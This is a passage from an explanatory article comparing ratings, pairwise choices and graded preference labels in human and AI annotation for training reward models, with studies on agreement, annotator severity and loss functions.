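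In the rating phase, the experts' mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. The expert at 81% used the scale almost as a binary choice. Different panels saw different paintings, which may explain part of the spread. But every category contained good, medium and poor paintings, so this is unlikely to explain a range as wide as 10% to 81%.

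Agreement was higher when the experts compared paintings directly:

| | Ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the experts' full rankings (Kendall's W, from 0 to 1) | 0.697 | 0.795 |
| Agreement on individual pairs (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.306 | 0.373 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 28.7% | 42.4% |
| Total working time | about 7 hours | about 108 hours |

The first row makes pairwise choice look better than it is, because the experts made about 12 times as many choices as ratings. The second and third rows are fairer because the team converted each expert's ratings into a win, loss or tie for the same 612 pairs, so each choice is compared with one pair of ratings. The experts had also seen all the paintings before they started comparing them, which could have raised agreement.

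Experts still differed in style when they made pairwise choices. Their tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Every expert chose painting A, the first in each pair, more than half the time, but the share ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%. They may have favoured the first painting, or the better painting may have appeared first more often.

### Three ways to judge a translation

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge machine translations in three ways. In pointwise error marking, they highlighted the errors in one translation and classed each as major or minor, and a formula turned the errors into a score. In side-by-side error marking, they did the same with two translations shown together. In side-by-side ranking, they marked no errors and compared two translations on a five-point scale,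 which ran from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

The same three people judged each translation in all three ways. To measure agreement, the team reduced every result to a win, a loss or a tie.

| | Pointwise error marking | Side-by-side error marking | Side-by-side ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's α, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
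| Krippendorff's α, English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English to German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Time per translation, compared with pointwise | – | about 20% more | about 60% less |

Agreement was low throughout. The comparative scale raised agreement by only 0.02 for Chinese and less than 0.01 for German, so its main advantage was speed. Marking errors side by side raised agreement more, especially for German.

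A likely reason is that translators found it easier to treat the two texts alike. When both translations from Chinese contained the same error, translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the texts separately and 68% if they saw them together. For German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. The pointwise data came from 2023 and the rest from 2024, so the translators' extra experience may explain some of the improvement.

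### Earlier experiments and what later work confirmed

In *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, Belz and Kow (2010) compared the two kinds of judgment in three pairs of experiments, on weather forecasts, descriptions of furniture and faces, and references to people in Wikipedia articles. In one experiment of each pair, people rated texts separately. In the other, they saw two texts and moved a slider towards the better one, going further for a stronger preference.

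Annotators agreed more about clarity when they compared outputs than when they rated them, in all three experiments. Kendall's W rose from 0.54 to 0.72, from 0.50 to 0.63 and from 0.47 to 0.57. Agreement about fluency changed little, falling slightly in two of the three. Comparison also produced more significant differences between systems in most cases, but two experiments had 2.5 and 3.5 times as many comparisons as ratings. In the experiment with equal numbers of each, there were more differences in clarity with comparison (26 against 19) and fewer in fluency (24 against 27).

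Belz and Kow concluded that people can express the strength of a preference consistently, partly because differences between evaluators mostly disappeared when they used the comparison sliders. But that test compares evaluators' average scores, and someone who pushes the slider far in both directions can have the same average as someone who barely moves it. In the Wikipedia experiment, evaluators always compared a text with the human original, so strong preferences would tend to point the same way and not cancel out. Evaluators in that experiment differed significantly on fluency.

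Later studies also found that comparison generally improves agreement, but not for every criterion. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), researchers had people either rank or rate summaries. Ranking was more reliable for coherence but not for repetition. The researchers suspect that when summaries had similarly little repetition, people ranked them almost arbitrarily because they couldn't mark ties. The studies of paintings and translations also found higher agreement with comparison, though the gains ranged from substantial to negligible.

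Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested their criticism of average ratings on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. Ninety crowdworkers each read five stories from every source, rated them from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance that one source was a better writer than another. The researchers expected people to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, to prefer human writers to the smallest model, and to see no difference between human writers and the largest model. The probability estimates matched all five expectations, while the ratings matched two.

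This is weaker evidence against ratings than it sounds. The average ratings did put the four models in the expected order, though two of the gaps weren't statistically significant. In the fifth case, people rated the largest model's stories above the human ones. The team considered this an error because earlier readers couldn't tell the two apart, but people can prefer one kind of story without knowing who wrote it. The experiment suggests that ratings are noisy, but it doesn't show the reversal that the theory allows.

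### Do the remedies work?

**Worked anchors** are examples that show what each score means. The painting experts studied reference paintings for every score before they began and could reopen them at any time, but their mean scores differed by up to 1.35 points. Kiritchenko and Mohammad gave example words for the two ends and the middle of their scale, but people changed more than a third of their repeated ratings. Neither project had a comparison group without anchors, so the differences might have been larger without them.

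Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that ratings from different people can be averaged safely if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outputs and on the score for each. A translation project can come close to this by showing raters a correct and an incorrect translation, but there is no single best story or best note to Marta to show them.

**Calibration rounds**, in which annotators score the same items and discuss their differences, can bring their standards closer. The researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project agreed much more often on pairs they had discussed, but that doesn't show how well they would agree on new pairs. Professional experience doesn't guarantee a shared standard either. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) found that translators who regularly marked errors as part of their work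 often had different score distributions. The researchers suspect that some translators were harsher and might call an error major when others would call it minor. Standards also drift after training, so a single round at the start of a long project is unlikely to be enough.

**Per-annotator normalisation** adjusts the scores afterwards. The most common version is the z-score:

z = (score − annotator's mean) / annotator's standard deviation

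Standardizing scores, by subtracting each annotator's mean and dividing by their standard deviation, can correct for differences in harshness. If a harsh annotator gives three outputs 1, 2 and 3 and a lenient one gives the same outputs 3, 4 and 5, both sets become −1.2, 0 and 1.2. But if the second annotator had received three better outputs, standardizing would erase a real difference in quality. It also can't correct for uneven steps between points on the scale.

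Riley and colleagues tested normalisation by drawing thousands of simulated studies from nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments and checking how often a repeat study gave the same ranking of systems. They recommend z-scores only weakly, because the biggest gains came in studies that were badly designed in other ways. They strongly recommend giving all the systems' outputs for one input to the same person, so that the same harsh and lenient judges rate every system.

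Comparative labels need a different adjustment. If an annotator usually prefers model B, subtracting their mean label removes the preference the project wanted to measure. Dividing each label by the annotator's typical preference strength keeps the direction. Song and colleagues left their ranking scores unadjusted because the scores could only run from −2 to 0, but people can use the same fixed range differently, as the painting experts did when rating from 1 to 5.

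A more thorough approach is to estimate severity along with quality. The many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989, does this with the formula

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − λ − τ_k

where P_k is the probability of giving score k, θ is the quality of the response, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, λ is the annotator's severity and τ_k is the threshold for moving from score k − 1 to k. Take a response with θ = 1.5, δ = 0 and a threshold of 0.5. When choosing between the two neighbouring scores, a lenient annotator with λ = −0.5 picks the higher one 82% of the time, and a harsh one with λ = 1 picks it 50% of the time.

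*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the many-facet Rasch model to ratings of hateful comments. The basic version gives each annotator one fixed severity, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that severity can drift and needs monitoring. Newer versions, described in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), allow for shifts in severity and differences in response style. All versions need enough responses rated by more than one annotator to distinguish a harsh annotator from a weak set of responses.

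**Best–worst scaling** avoids scores altogether. Annotators see several items, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, the answer settles five of the six possible pairs and leaves only B against C. An item's score is

(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

so a word that people saw 80 times and chose as most positive 50 times and most negative 10 times scores 0.5.

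Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best–worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale on 3,207 words and phrases, using the same number of annotations for each method. They split each method's annotations into random halves and checked how well the two resulting rankings matched. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

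Best–worst scaling reached the same 0.95 as the ratings with 30% as many annotations, but each annotation requires reading four items. Han and colleagues cite an estimate that the method takes about 4.5 times as long as assigning categories. If that held here, best–worst scaling would take 35% more time in total than the ratings. Four long chatbot responses would also be much harder to keep in mind than four words. If the best two are nearly equal, the annotator still has to pick one, as in any forced choice.

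Han and colleagues found that when people judged how positive product reviews were, a simple slider produced rankings nearly as good as those from repeated best–worst judgments, for less money. Average ratings from the slider and from a seven-point scale each had a correlation of 0.88 with the stars the reviewers had given. Chatbot replies were harder to rate consistently, with a correlation of only about 0.3 between different people's slider ratings.

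### What a plain choice can't show

Unlike a binary choice or a comparative scale, ratings can show whether either response is any good. If an annotator gives ratings of 5 and 4 to one pair of notes addressed to Marta, and 2 and 1 to another pair, only the ratings show that the second pair needs rewriting.

Ratings can also reveal rare but serious failures. Suppose model X gives the better answer to 90 of 100 medical questions and dangerous advice on the other ten. Its 90% win rate doesn't show how bad those ten answers were. An average rating could also hide the problem. If X gets 90 fives and ten ones, it averages 4.6 and beats a model that scores 4 every time. But a developer who has the individual ratings can count how many answers were rated 1.

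Ratings also take less work for large collections. An expert can cover 50 paintings with 50 ratings, but would need 1,225 comparisons to judge every pair. Even a consistent ranking of landscapes doesn't show how they compare with figure paintings unless someone has compared paintings across the two groups or put both groups on a common scale.

The painting researchers therefore combined the two methods. They ordered the paintings by the experts' choices and fixed the scale with a few paintings that the experts had rated almost identically. Two statistical models then produced scores that differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without those paintings. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because the researchers pulled both models towards the same ratings.

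## Do separate ratings and direct choices pick the same winner?

If an annotator gives one note to Marta a 6 and the other a 5, we would expect them to choose the first when the two appear side by side. Developers assume this whenever they turn ratings into preference pairs, as Cohere did for its instruction-following data. A 2023 experiment suggested that ratings and direct choices produce different results more often than the same one, but most of the differences involved a tie rather than a reversal.

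### The 2023 experiment

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had Alpaca-7B, a small and now long outdated model, write five responses to each of 5,200 instructions. In one task, annotators rated a single response from 1 to 7, considering accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own subjective judgment. In the other, they saw two responses to the same instruction and chose one or clicked "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". The team then converted the ratings into choices, counting the higher-rated response as the winner and equal ratings as a tie.

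Crowdworkers judged 500 pairs both ways, and GPT-3.5 judged about 42,000. This is how the human results compare:

| | Choice: tie | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: response 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: response 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods gave the same result in the three cells on the diagonal, which add up to 40.6%. The abstract reports the rest as disagreement on 60% of pairs. Grouping the cells differently shows what kind of disagreement it was:

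| | Humans | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One method gave a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Opposite winners, as a share of pairs where both methods named one | 34% | 38% |

About three-quarters of the human disagreements involve a tie, and many of these are not contradictions. A tie in the ratings means only that both responses got the same whole number. About 80% of the responses scored 5, 6 or 7. If those three scores were equally likely, two such responses would tie by chance a third of the time. Rounding can add more ties. In their worked examples, Bansal and colleagues averaged three people's ratings and rounded the result, so averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both become 5.

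In 27.5% of the human pairs, the ratings tied but the direct choice had a winner, so the rating scale may have hidden a small preference. In another 17.5%, the ratings differed but the direct choice was a tie, which is harder to explain this way.

GPT-3.5's ties in the choice task arose differently, because its prompt allowed only two answers. The team asked GPT-3.5 about each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses, and recorded a tie if it chose a different response the second time. The paper describes these ties as hedging, but they show that the order affected GPT-3.5's choice, not that it judged the responses equal.

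The 60% figure is correct if a tie counts as an answer like any other, but the two methods gave opposite winners in 14% of the human pairs. When both methods gave a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time, compared with half the time for pure guessing. Anyone who drops the ties and trains on the rest would still get many contradictory labels.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Thirteen people gave the ratings and a different thirteen made the choices. Later work sometimes overlooks this. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, for example, cites the experiment as evidence that ratings and choices disagree even when they come from the same annotators. Some of the disagreement may just come from ordinary differences between the two groups of people.

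In a separate check on the choice task, the team compared one annotator's answer with the majority answer of three others. They gave full credit for a match and half credit if only one side called a tie, and the agreement score was 62.7%. Scored the same way, the ratings and choices in the human table above agree at 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1%. The two methods therefore agreed about as well as one person making choices agreed with the majority of three others.

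The comparison isn't exact because the labels in the table pool three people's answers, which should make them steadier than one person's. If the method made no difference, two pooled labels should agree more than 62.7% of the time, so the method may have a real effect. Measuring that effect would require a second group of people to repeat each task.

Two further checks don't settle the question. Bansal and colleagues recalculated the disagreement rate with different sets of three annotators, and it hardly changed (standard deviation 1.6 points). But the rate could be stable even if noise caused all of the disagreement. They also collected ratings with both responses on the screen, and these disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of pairs. They take this to mean that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together, but any two rounds of annotation on these pairs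 might disagree about that much.

People also contradict their own ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where the same person gave inconsistent ratings to the same response to the same prompt. It classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where the content gave people no plausible basis for a stable preference, and 14 as "constructed preferences", where people could reasonably judge the content in several conflicting ways. The two ratings differed by over 30 points on average in both groups. Contradictions can therefore be large even when the rating method stays the same, though a sample of only inconsistent cases can't show how often they happen.

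### Why might the method change the winner?

Bansal and colleagues offer two explanations, the first being that the inconsistent pairs were closer in quality. Human ratings of the two responses differed by 1.28 points on average when ratings and choices gave opposite winners, compared with 1.58 when they gave the same winner. If the ratings were whole numbers, the smallest possible difference was 1, so at least 72% of the inconsistent pairs were one point apart. The four people who judged each pair by choice also leaned less towards one response in the inconsistent pairs.

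This fits with either noise or a real effect, since small errors are enough to flip a close pair, and a small change in what annotators pay attention to could flip it too.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which studies AI judges, argues that the comparisons that account for most of the inconsistency often matter least for recovering people's rankings. A developer who only wants to rank models may therefore be able to tolerate these disagreements, but they are a bigger concern for someone who trains a reward model on every label.

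The second explanation is that annotators weigh qualities differently in the two tasks. According to the abstract, they rate denser responses higher but prefer accuracy when they compare two responses. But the paper's first worked example shows the opposite. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about peeling, featuring "PersonX" and "PersonY". Response 1 was a short question without a blank. Response 2 was a long story about sharing an orange that gave away the answer at the end. The raters gave Response 1 a 4 and Response 2 a 2, mostly because Response 2 broke so many of the rules. However, two of the three people who compared them chose Response 2, and one of those two called Response 1 "kind of boring".

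The team collected written explanations for only 50 instructions, so it is unclear which qualities benefit from which method. The explanations differed more generally in another example, where people who rated a response mainly said why it was good, and people who chose between two pointed out differences, such as one sounding slightly unnatural. Comparison plausibly draws attention to whatever differs between the responses, and rating to the instruction.

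### Preference reversals in gambling

Psychologists had already found that the form of a question can change people's preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, asked 261 male undergraduates to judge pairs of bets. In each pair, the "P bet" had a higher probability of winning, and the "$ bet" offered more money. For example, a P bet might offer a 90% chance of winning $4 and a $ bet a 30% chance of winning $12, so that both are worth $3.60 on average.

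The students first chose the bet they preferred from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. Students who had chosen the P bet often put a higher price on the $ bet. The three experiments differed in whether students named a buying or a selling price, and whether they played the bets for real or received an hourly wage.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by how people price a bet. People start with the amount they could win, then adjust it downwards for the bet's other features, so the prize dominates the price. A choice between bets has no such natural starting point, so the prize has less influence. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* later reported the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people give more weight to information that matches the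 form of the answer, as a prize matches a price because both are amounts of money.

Something similar could happen with text. Suppose one note to Marta is charming but omits the 10 pm time, and another is curt but includes it. An annotator who rates the charming note on its own might compare it with the instruction and take off points for the missing time. An annotator who sees both notes together might be struck more by the difference in charm. The example about peeling fits this pattern.

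The gambling experiments, however, give much stronger evidence of an effect. The same people did both tasks, and the reversals went in a predictable direction, with people choosing the safer bet but putting a higher price on the riskier one. Random errors alone would not favour that direction. In the table from Bansal and colleagues, the two kinds of reversal are about equally common (7.8% and 6.4%), but "response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary labels, so these figures can't be used to check for a consistent direction. A better test would have the same people rate and compare pairs in which one response follows the instruction more closely and the other is better written. If reversals mostly favoured the better-written response in direct choices, noise would be an unlikely explanation.

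Lichtenstein and Slovic did not think that reversals had to be irrational. A person may have no fixed ranking of the two bets and work out a preference only when asked. In that case, neither the price nor the choice is the person's "true" preference. The same may apply to ratings and choices of text.

### Do stronger judges agree with themselves more?

Ratings and preferences match much better when the same people give both at the same time. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the preference labels correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores. When annotators strongly preferred one response, its score was 3 or 4 points higher in 93.4% of cases.

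This is an easier test than the one in 2023. Annotators saw both responses when they rated them, and they may have chosen a preference that matched the scores they had just entered. The team also removed outlying labels and pairs with large disagreements. The result shows that people can answer consistently within one sitting, but not that ratings made separately would have picked the same winners.

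The painting experts, who did the two tasks separately, also discussed the paintings and sorted them into high, medium and low quality. The team then tested how often each method ranked three paintings, one from each group, in the right order. The ratings did so 86% of the time and the choices 92%, so both methods found most of the large differences. The study also reports that experts agreed with each other more on choices than on ratings even when the team used equal numbers of judgments for both, so a difference in the number of judgments doesn't explain the gap. The gap tended to be larger for more subjective criteria such as artistic conception.

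Most newer replications with text use AI judges. Bansal and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 was inconsistent on 50% of pairs, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, counted disagreements in the same way, including ties, on 10,800 pairs:

| Judge | Ratings and choices disagreed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% |
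| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model | 58.8% |

The rates for most judges are much lower than in 2023, but the pairs were probably easier. The responses in the newer pairs came from a range of models and covered every score level evenly, while those in the earlier pairs all came from one small model. The reasoning model's rate was about twice as high as that of the Llama model of the same size. The team suspects that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do better.

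The *TrustJudge* experiments also suggest that coarse ratings cause part of the problem. They replaced the five-point scale with a 100-point scale and, instead of taking a single whole number, averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. The disagreement rate fell from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o. The judges were the same, so some of the original disagreement came from rounding different judgments to the same number.

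Coarse scores can miss a large share of the preferences found by direct comparison. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 AI judges rate responses that GPT-4 had already compared. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave a higher score to the response GPT-4 preferred in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. Many of the remaining pairs may be ties, and in some the judge may have disagreed with GPT-4. The ratings were also unstable. When a judge rated the same response ten times, at least one in five of its scores differed from its most common score.

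Direct choices may be more sensitive than separate ratings, but they can also let AI judges be swayed by qualities they were told to ignore. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) created pairs in which both responses followed all the formatting instructions, but one was more assertive, wordier or more flattering. They told the judges to consider only the formatting, so a tie was the right answer. Separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge, while direct choices tied in only 2% to 7%.

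In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite the response a judge had rejected, adding one of these features. The judge switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of direct choices, but in only 9% of cases when it scored the responses separately. The team concludes that separate scores are more robust. But the rewriting may also have improved some responses, in which case switching was reasonable. Coarse scores also make switches less likely because they don't register small differences, including real differences in quality.

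These results are about language models, and people may behave differently. When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people to compare pairs that differed mainly in features like these, they slightly disfavoured the exaggerated versions.

### Can the choice of method change which model wins?

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the annotation method affects how finished systems rank. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the response it scored highest. This technique, best-of-64 sampling, improves the output without retraining the language model. People then compared the selected responses with those of OpenAI's DaVinci-003, either by choosing directly or by rating each response. Ties counted as half a win.

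When people chose directly, ordinary Alpaca responses had a win rate of 33.9%. Selecting with the rating-trained reward model raised it to 39.2%, and selecting with the choice-trained one raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the responses instead, the advantage of training on choices disappeared:

| Gain in win rate over ordinary Alpaca | People chose directly | People gave ratings |
|---|---|---|
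| Reward model trained on choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

A developer who used only direct choices would conclude that training on choices works about twice as well, while one who used only ratings would see no meaningful difference.

More ties in the ratings could explain part of this. But if ties were as common here as in the team's first experiment, they would reduce an 11.2-point gain only to about 9.6 points. Chance could also account for much of the difference between 45.1% and 39.2%, which has a margin of error of up to about 6 points with one judgment per instruction.

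Other versions of the experiment showed the same pattern. With a different type of reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge, the choice-trained system led by 47.3% to 43.9% under direct choice, while the rating-trained one led by 47.7% to 42.0% under rating. The pattern also held when the team converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the same loss, so a difference in loss doesn't explain it.

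However, GPT-3.5 had also produced the training labels, so a reward model trained on them may learn GPT-3.5's habits when choosing and then do well when GPT-3.5 chooses again. The human results are stronger evidence because people supplied none of the training labels, but they come from a single experiment with a small gap. Until someone repeats it with current models, it is safest not to treat win rates from direct choices and win rates from ratings as the same measurement.

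### Six interfaces for giving feedback

In a labeling project, the form affects the model much later, through the data it collects. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* examined a setting in which each answer immediately influenced what people saw next. The study dates from 2022 but came out in October 2026. Its 360 participants gave feedback on text summaries or image colours, and an algorithm used their answers to suggest new versions. Participants could stop after a few rounds if they were satisfied, and the task ended after 20 rounds.

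The interfaces ranged from a slider for one item to a ranking that allowed ties and let people show the distances between items. Thirty people used each interface for each task.

Choosing between two items was faster than rating one at a time. Comparing two summaries did not take significantly longer than rating a single summary, and comparing two images took less time than rating one. People who rated single items with a slider also went through more rounds before they stopped. Ranking several items took longer per round than comparing two, but not significantly longer per item.

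The interface also affected how often people expressed indifference. Those who ranked items with distances marked the most ties. In the text task, people who had to give a strict ranking clicked "I don't know" about six times as often as those who could rank items equally. Some of them probably used it in place of the missing tie option.

There is less evidence that any interface produced better results. The summaries got shorter over the rounds, but their overlap with a human-written summary did not improve on standard measures. The paper says ranking with distances led to higher estimated preference scores than all the other interfaces, but for text, its own table shows no significant difference from the other two rankings. These scores also come partly from the algorithm's model of what each person wanted, so they are not an independent measure of quality.

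The results on satisfaction are also unclear. For text, the average was 57.0 out of 100 with the single slider and 63.8 with the choice between two. The paper describes this difference as non-significant, but its table gives a p-value below 0.001. For images, satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two interfaces.

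## What do graded labels add when a reward model is trained?

Projects often ask annotators how much better the chosen response is, then discard the answer. Anthropic's 2022 assistant project reduced its eight-point scale to two values, chosen and rejected, for training. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta merged the top two of Llama 3's four grades into one label and dropped every pair with a lower grade.

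### Why throw the strength away?

One reason to ignore preference strength is convenience, since the Bradley–Terry loss has no term for it. A developer who wants to use it has to change the loss and choose extra numbers, such as how many "slightly better" labels are worth one "much better" label.

Graded labels are noisy. Annotators disagree about what "slightly" and "much" mean, and they may reverse many of their "slightly better" choices when they see the pair again. Reward models are also less accurate on pairs with weak grades. Llama 2's reward model for helpfulness matched annotators' choices on 81% of the helpfulness pairs they had marked "significantly better", but on only 55% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure".

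However, weak grades can make up much of the data a project has paid for. Llama 3's rule would have removed 43% of the pairs with a winner in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, because they were labeled "slightly better". The remaining pairs would also be unusually easy, while a reward model in use often has to separate similar answers from the same language model.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that the size of a preference matters whenever outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a language model can give a safe answer that always scores 1, or a risky answer that scores 2 nine times out of ten and −10 otherwise. The risky answer averages 0.8, so reinforcement learning favours the safe one. If the bad outcome scored −5, the risky answer would average 1.3 and reinforcement learning would favour it instead. The three outcomes are in the same order in both cases, so the order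 alone can't determine which answer is better.

Graded labels can also suggest the outcome of comparisons that nobody made. If A is rated much better than C but only slightly better than B, then B is probably better than C.

### Four ways to keep it

Write g for the score gap r_chosen − r_rejected. The ordinary loss is −log σ(g), which is 0.31 at a gap of 1.

For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m from the gap:

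L = −log σ(g − m)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) lists 3, 2, 1 and 0 as one set of margins that Meta tried, with 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for the lowest grade. When the reward scores of the two responses differ by 1 in favor of the preferred one, a margin of 3 raises the loss from 0.31 to 2.13. Training therefore keeps widening the gap on pairs labelled "significantly better" long after the ordinary loss would have leveled off.

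*HelpSteer2-Preference* objects that the model already picks the right response in this example, and that such a high loss could push it away from correct predictions. That can't happen on the pair itself, because the gradient always widens the gap between the two scores, but the model may improve pairs it already has right at the expense of others. The margin also distorts the scores. If 75% of annotators call A slightly better and 25% call B slightly better, the ordinary loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10, which corresponds to a 75% preference for A. With a margin of 1 on every label, it is lowest at a gap of 1.78, or 86%.

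The same team's alternative is to multiply the loss by the strength:

L = −m log σ(g)

The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by m, which is 3 for "much better" pairs, 2 for the middle grade and 1 for slight preferences. This has the same effect as showing the model each "much better" pair three times. If the model scores the much better response 1 point above the other, the scaled loss is 0.94. The penalty is heaviest for serious mistakes. If the model scores the much better response 3 points below the other, the scaled loss is 9.15, compared with 6.00 for the margin loss and 3.05 for the ordinary one. The team expects scaling to limit the damage from annotation errors, since these are more common among slight preferences, which have the lowest weight.

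Like averaging graded labels, scaling the loss can overturn a majority. If one annotator says "A much better" and two say "B slightly better", the scaled loss is lowest when A's reward is higher than B's by log(3/2), or about 0.41.

Soft labels replace the certain winner with a probability p:

L = −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g)

Graded labels can be converted into soft labels, which set a target probability p that the preferred response is better. Apple used soft labels for its language models in 2024. Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as possible targets for four grades. The loss is lowest when σ(g) equals p, where g is the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses, so a target of 0.75 is met at a gap of 1.10. If the gap grows beyond that, training narrows it.

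This treats strength of preference as if it were agreement among people, and the two can differ. If two copies of a note to Marta were identical except for a typo in one, almost everyone would prefer the clean copy but call it only slightly better. A target of 0.75 implies that a quarter of people would choose the one with the typo. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. That gives the target a clear meaning, but annotators then have to predict other people's choices as well as make their own.

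Afsharrad and colleagues instead use the ordered logit model, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It divides the line of possible score gaps into bands, one for each answer. With thresholds t₁ and t₂, and g now standing for r_A − r_B,

P("A much better") = σ(g − t₂)

P("A slightly better") = σ(g − t₁) − σ(g − t₂)

P("about the same") = σ(g + t₁) − σ(g − t₁)

and the two answers in favour of B mirror the first two. At a gap of 1, with thresholds of ±0.5 and ±2, the five answers from "A much better" to "B much better" have probabilities of about 27%, 35%, 20%, 14% and 5%. The loss is −log of the probability of the answer the annotator gave. With only t₁, this is the Rao–Kupper model of ties.

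The reward model learns the thresholds along with the scores, so the developer doesn't have to decide how far apart "slightly" and "much" are. But if the model has put every training pair in the right band, doubling all the scores and thresholds makes its predictions more confident and lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this growth has no limit, so they add a penalty on the squares of the thresholds.

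The next table shows how strongly each loss moves the two scores for a "much better" pair whose gap is still small and for a "slightly better" pair whose gap is already large.

| Loss | "Much better", gap of 1 | "Slightly better", gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | widens, 0.27 | widens, 0.02 |
| Margin of 3 or 1 | widens, 0.88 | widens, 0.05 |
| Scaled by 3 or 1 | widens, 0.81 | widens, 0.02 |
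| Soft label of 0.95 or 0.75 | widens, 0.22 | narrows, 0.23 |
| Thresholds at ±0.5 and ±2 | widens, 0.73 | narrows, 0.85 |

If a reward model scores two responses too far apart when an annotator rated them as slightly different, that single label can reduce the gap only if training uses soft labels or thresholds. Margins and scaling only strengthen the push to separate the scores when the rated difference is large.

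### The best case: labels made by a model

Liu and colleagues tested soft labels under ideal conditions. They took a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs and replaced its binary labels with the judgments of a large reward model trained on the same data. For each pair, the model's scores give a probability z that response A is better. The team then used z to draw labels on scales with different numbers of levels, keeping the average label equal to z.

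Suppose the preference z is 0.74. A binary label is 1 with probability 74% and 0 otherwise. On a three-level scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, the label is 1 with probability 48% and 0.5 with probability 52%. On a five-level scale of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, it is 0.8 with probability 80% and 0.5 with probability 20%. All three labels average 0.74, but the standard deviation falls from 0.44 to 0.25 to 0.12, so a finer label is a less noisy measure of the same preference.

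The team trained two small reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score the better of two responses higher. The response pairs come from different sources than the training data.

| Training labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
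| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability z | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Going from binary to five-level labels raised accuracy by 4.3 points for Llama and 3.5 for Gemma. Most of the gain came from adding a middle option. Going from three levels to five added only 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, five-level labels raised accuracy by less than half a point over binary ones.

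Liu and colleagues also prove that finer labels never increase a reward model's ability to fit random noise, which statisticians measure with Rademacher complexity. The proof assumes that labels are unbiased on every scale, meaning that their average equals the share of the population that prefers A. The team calls this assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after a 1907 report by Francis Galton in which 787 people's guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound less than its actual weight.

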